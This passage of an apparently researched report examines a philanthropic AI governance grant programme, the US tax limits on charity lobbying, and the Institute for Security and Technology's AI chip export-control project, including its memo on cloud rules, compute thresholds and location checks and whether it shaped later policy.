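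One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that groups can game explicit targets. If a funder counts meetings with Congress, for example, a group can arrange hundreds of useless ones. Green-Lowe answered that the funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and could overrule the total score if it gave a reason. Rejected applicants would at least have learned from their scores what to improve. But the hard part of the judgement is estimating how much a draft bill reduces the chance of a catastrophe, which can't be counted the way apartments can.

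### What US law lets a grant pay for

US tax law made advocacy harder to fund than drafting. Section 501(c)(3) charities can receive tax-deductible gifts, but they may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. Section 501(c)(4) groups, such as CAIP, may lobby freely for their cause, but their donors generally get no deduction.

Many charities can choose to have their lobbying judged by how much they spend on it. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 of their charitable spending and smaller percentages of spending above that. A charity with CAIP's $1.6 million budget could spend $230,000 a year on lobbying, too little to fund an organisation whose main purpose is lobbying.

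Private foundations face tighter rules, because a tax penalty in effect stops them from paying for lobbying. They can still give general support to a charity that lobbies, as long as they do not earmark the money for lobbying. They can also fund the non-lobbying parts of a project.

Lobbying here means trying to influence legislation, so charities can still do much policy development. A charity can draft a regulation and urge an agency to adopt it, because agency rules do not count as legislation. It can publish a study that favours a particular bill if the study sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own view. It can also give technical advice to a legislative committee that asks for it in writing. But the think tank would normally be lobbying if it sent its SB 53 amendment to a state senator and urged her to introduce it.

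Open Philanthropy did not exclude groups that lobby, and it listed 501(c)(4) organisations among those that could receive general support. Its older guide also mentions an affiliated 501(c)(4) fund to which it could recommend grants. Such money was scarce, however. When Open Philanthropy rejected CAIP, it cited an "especially high bar" for 501(c)(4) groups, partly because of their tax treatment.

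### The complaint against the request's wording

At least on paper, the request covered much of the work that "Orphaned Policies" said was missing, including drafting. Its definition of policy development would have included a proposal to write the antitrust waiver or to work out the minimum insurance cover.

The advice on research projects fits Green-Lowe's account better. Open Philanthropy favoured project leaders with a record of "high-quality research" and did not mention experience of writing laws. Research with potential implications for policy could qualify even if policy was not its main focus. The seven examples of research it could fund included a study of trends in computing power and an explainer on language models, but no draft bill. A former legislative lawyer with no publications could still apply, but would have had to explain why drafting statutes was an equivalent qualification.

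The organisation that Green-Lowe thought was missing would have had the most trouble getting funded. It would have been new and had several jobs, which the request discouraged, and its last job would have been taking bills to legislators, which many donors could not pay for. Its founders would have had a better chance if they had applied for money only for the drafting.

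## The grants that followed and what they produced

When the request closed in January 2026, Coefficient Giving said it was excited about the applications it had funded so far, but it did not list them. Readers have to use the published descriptions of individual grants to infer which ones came from the request.

### Tracing a grant to the request

According to their descriptions, some grants were funded through a request for proposals for "projects related to the responsible governance of AI". The 2024 call was the AI governance team's first, so a grant from early 2025 with this wording almost certainly came from it. Two such grants are known. One is for the Institute for Security and Technology's chip project, which also appears in Open Philanthropy's list of grants. The other is for AI governance research at the Carnegie Endowment and is described on its own Good Ventures page, *Carnegie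 Endowment for International Peace — AI Governance Research (2025)*.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Closest subject area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology (IST) | March 2025 | $240,597 | Find out why export controls on AI chips fail, and design a multi-agency programme to enforce them | Policy development |
| Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | April 2025 | $443,732 over two years | Research on the international AI governance ecosystem and frontier AI companies | International AI governance |

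No grant from late 2025 or 2026 is known to carry the wording. The two grants total $684,329. Funding under the request was at least that much and probably much more, because staff may not have added the wording every time and the public grants database is incomplete. Both grants are near the bottom of the request's usual range. Carnegie's comes to about $222,000 a year, and IST planned its project to last one year.

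Neither description names a subject area, so the subject areas in the last column are a judgement. IST's grant fits policy development because IST promised to design how government agencies would enforce the law. The grant also overlaps with technical AI governance, which included the governance of computing power, but the technology was only part of the project.

Carnegie's project, led by Matt Sheehan, fits international governance better because its stated subject is how AI governance works across countries. The reference to frontier companies also brings it close to company policy. The description doesn't commit Sheehan's team to writing a proposal that a government could adopt, but they might still write one, and that part of the work would count as policy development.

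### How the amounts compare

Open Philanthropy gave far more to AI policy groups in the same period through grants whose descriptions do not mention the request. In April 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, received $11,510,081 over two years, about 48 times the IST grant (Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*). In June 2025 the Centre for the Governance of AI received $2.8 million for research and for training people to enter the field (Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*). Open Philanthropy also recommended $3 million over two years for the Center for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit whose work includes policy research and development.

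In November 2024, four months after the request opened, the Tony Blair Institute received a smaller grant of $636,000 over two years. Good Ventures' *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change — AI Governance Initiatives* (2024) describes plans by Jakob Mökander and his team to publish papers on AI governance, host roundtables and prepare policy briefings. This work would have suited the request, but the description does not mention the request, and topic alone is a poor guide to whether a grant came from it.

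The omission does not prove that these organisations never used the form. IAPS and the Centre for the Governance of AI had earlier grants, so they may well have gone straight to their grant investigators. But Carnegie also had an earlier grant, from March 2022, and its 2025 funding came through the request. The larger grants are therefore useful for comparing scale, but there are no grounds to count them as results of the request.

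### The chip enforcement problem and IST's plan

The US has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have repeatedly got around the rules. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cited an estimate that they moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one to two cutting-edge AI supercomputers by the standards of early 2026.

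In December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, which disrupted a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. At $40,000 a chip, that is about 4,000 chips, or less than 1% of the estimated total. There were several similar cases, but the comparison suggests that enforcement was missing most of the chips.

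The agency responsible is the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described BIS as "chronically understaffed and underfunded" (CNAS (2025)) and criticized it for mostly punishing violations after the fact instead of looking for the shell companies and transit routes that smugglers were known to use.

IST, a think tank on technology and national security, told the White House about its project in March 2025, the month of the grant. In IST's *Comments in response to the OSTP’s Request for Information* (2025), chief executive Philip Reiner and chief trust officer Steve Kelly wrote that China was "too often evading" export controls. They based this on their team's experience in government and on anecdotes from public sources. They also led the funded project, which was meant to provide stronger evidence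 for the claim.

The plan was to identify the root causes of compliance failure, discuss them in workshops, and then develop a "comprehensive framework" for enforcement by several agencies. IST launched the project on 28 May 2025 and said it would also work with international partners (IST, 2025).

Starting with causes made sense because different causes need different remedies. If customers are deceiving honest exporters, the exporters need better information about buyers. Deterring dishonest exporters requires inspections and informants, so that they fear getting caught. And if BIS already knows about suspicious shipments but has nobody to follow up on them, new reporting duties will only add to the backlog.

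An interagency strike force on export enforcement already existed before the grant and had issued orders cutting off 29 businesses from US technology, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Enforcement Strike Force Expands*. A framework proposing closer cooperation between agencies would also have to show where that arrangement fell short.

IST presented the project as a matter of national security and American competitiveness and said little about global catastrophe. The connection to the request was probably computing power, since a government that does not know where the chips are would have trouble limiting who can train the most dangerous models.

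### What IST published

IST published the project's first comments in August 2025, after Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. In IST's *Q&A* (2025), Jennifer Tang, who worked on the project, warned that the deal made export controls look negotiable and could weaken their credibility with allies and rivals.

The main publication is Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a six-page memo from February 2026 based partly on discussions in a working group IST convened. It covers two policy changes: BIS had become willing to license sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to China, and Congress was considering controls on computing power that foreign users rent over the internet.

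In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell H200s to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, and licensees had to identify the downstream users. Tang and Tran doubted that anyone could enforce these conditions inside China, where shell companies can hide the real user and buyers can move chips after import. They cited an estimate that Chinese entities could buy just under a million H200s under the policy, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year.

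They also doubted that the sales would keep China dependent on American chips, which was apparently the policy's long-term aim. Beijing was reportedly approving some imports only if companies also bought domestic chips, in a 70:30 ratio. If so, the imports would fill a temporary gap while Chinese factories caught up.

A company that cannot import chips can rent time on them in another country. Working-group members discussed a "tiered cloud", in which the most powerful hardware would come with stricter identity checks and limits on location, while ordinary cloud use stayed open. They thought this was "quite doable" for data centres overseas, because the US can attach conditions when it approves the chips for export. It is harder for data centres in the US, because those chips are not exported. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed, would give BIS clearer authority in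 those cases.

Rules of this kind often apply only above a certain amount of computing, so a customer can evade them by splitting the work. Several members thought the threshold might have to be ten times lower to catch a job spread over ten clusters. Detecting split jobs also raises a privacy problem, because a cloud provider has to compare customers' payments, login times and patterns of use, and most of those customers will be doing nothing wrong. Other members replied that frontier training uses so much more computing than ordinary research that even a lower threshold could spare most users.

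Tang and Tran also warned that tighter cloud rules could increase smuggling or move business to providers outside the US.

The location check in the draft Chip Security Act, a signal exchange between a chip and a server, can locate the chip only roughly. The chip's reply cannot travel faster than light, so the time it takes sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. The prototypes the working group discussed were accurate to within a few hundred miles. That could distinguish a chip in Texas from one in Shanghai, but could not reliably show that a chip in Hanoi, about 100 miles from the Chinese border, was outside China. Members therefore saw location checks as a way to decide which chips to inspect, and did not expect the checks alone to prevent smuggling.

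The memo is useful analysis, but it contains few recommendations. Measured against the questions an official would ask before acting, its main ideas are still at an early stage:

| Idea | What the memo offers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered cloud | Stricter checks for frontier hardware, such as Nvidia's Blackwell chips | Which exact products it covers, who audits providers, and the penalties |
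| Usage thresholds | A reason to set them about ten times lower | The number, how long providers keep customer data, and who may see it |
| Location checks | A case for using rough signals to prioritise inspections | Who must install them, and what happens when a chip goes silent |
| Intelligence-led enforcement | The suggestion that intelligence agencies may be best placed to support it | Which agency leads, and what it can share with BIS |

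The last row matters most because IST had promised a division of work between agencies. Tang and Tran only asked whether the intelligence agencies were now best placed to make enforcement credible. They also asked whether US export controls were ultimately meant to slow China down, keep its military from using the chips, or make it dependent on American technology. That was a fair question, and it may partly explain why the framework was hard to write. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described US policy as facing a choice between bargaining with China and strict enforcement.

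Other researchers drafted proposals in more detail. About two weeks after IST launched its project, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published the working paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). One appendix contains proposed text for the export regulations that would require that BIS be notified of AI chip exports. The researchers also wanted a whistleblower programme, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). IAPS later published an implementation guide limited to measures that would take about a year to put in place (Avellar, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*).

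IST does not appear to have published its framework. Tang and Tran promised "more to come later this year", but on 29 November 2026 IST's online export control archive listed the same two items as in February, a memo and an announcement. On the project's page, *AI Chip Export Control Initiative*, IST still wrote in August that it "is launching" the effort. An archive page is weak evidence, and IST may have given officials a framework in private. Still, a year-long project that began in May 2025 should have finished by mid-2026.

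### Uptake or coincidence

As of December 2026, there is no known direct evidence that the government took up IST's work, such as an official citing it, a bill borrowing its wording, or a congressional aide crediting a briefing. The government did many of the things IST favoured, but it started most of them too early for the project to have caused them.

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (CSIS), the same month IST launched its project. In its AI Action Plan that July, the Trump administration told the Commerce Department to look into location verification and work with the intelligence agencies to find where chips were being diverted (Mondaq's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan*). Two days after the plan's release, IST (2025) said the plan "notes these same challenges" and that IST's own investigation "will lead to recommendations". IST's March letter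 could have influenced the plan somewhat, but IST wrote the letter before doing the research and did not mention location verification in it.

Civil and criminal penalties also rose before the memo appeared, from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to BIS. One case, which concerned chip-design software rather than smuggled AI chips, accounted for $95 million of the 2025 total. In February 2026 a BIS official told Congress about a proposed 123% budget increase (Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026)). More money would help with the staffing problem, but the proposal came too soon after the memo to be a response to it.

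The policy most likely to reflect the memo's influence is a rule that Commerce issued on 16 November 2026, nine months after the memo. The rule was meant to stop companies based in countries such as China from training advanced models on American chips in overseas data centres. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that data centres and exporters must check who owns or controls their customers. Commerce also began to require licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because it considered the risk of buyers sending the chips elsewhere unusually high there. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) described the rule as a restriction on China's remote access to advanced computing power.

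This is close to what IST's working group had called "quite doable", and the timing means the group could have influenced it. But BIS was already moving in this direction in January. Tang and Tran noted that its H200 licences required companies to disclose remote users and barred unauthorised remote access by third parties. Johnson's report does not mention IST. Commerce also skipped the usual public comment period, so there are no submissions on a draft rule that might show whose arguments it considered.

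It is even harder to tell whether IST's memo influenced Congress, because many others were asking for similar measures. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a range of export control bills in April 2026, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). In June, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee that members had introduced a "historic package" of such bills. In August, a coalition asked House leaders to put chip controls in the annual defence bill (Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* (2026)). Even if congressional staff read the memo and found it useful, these bills would probably look much the same without it.
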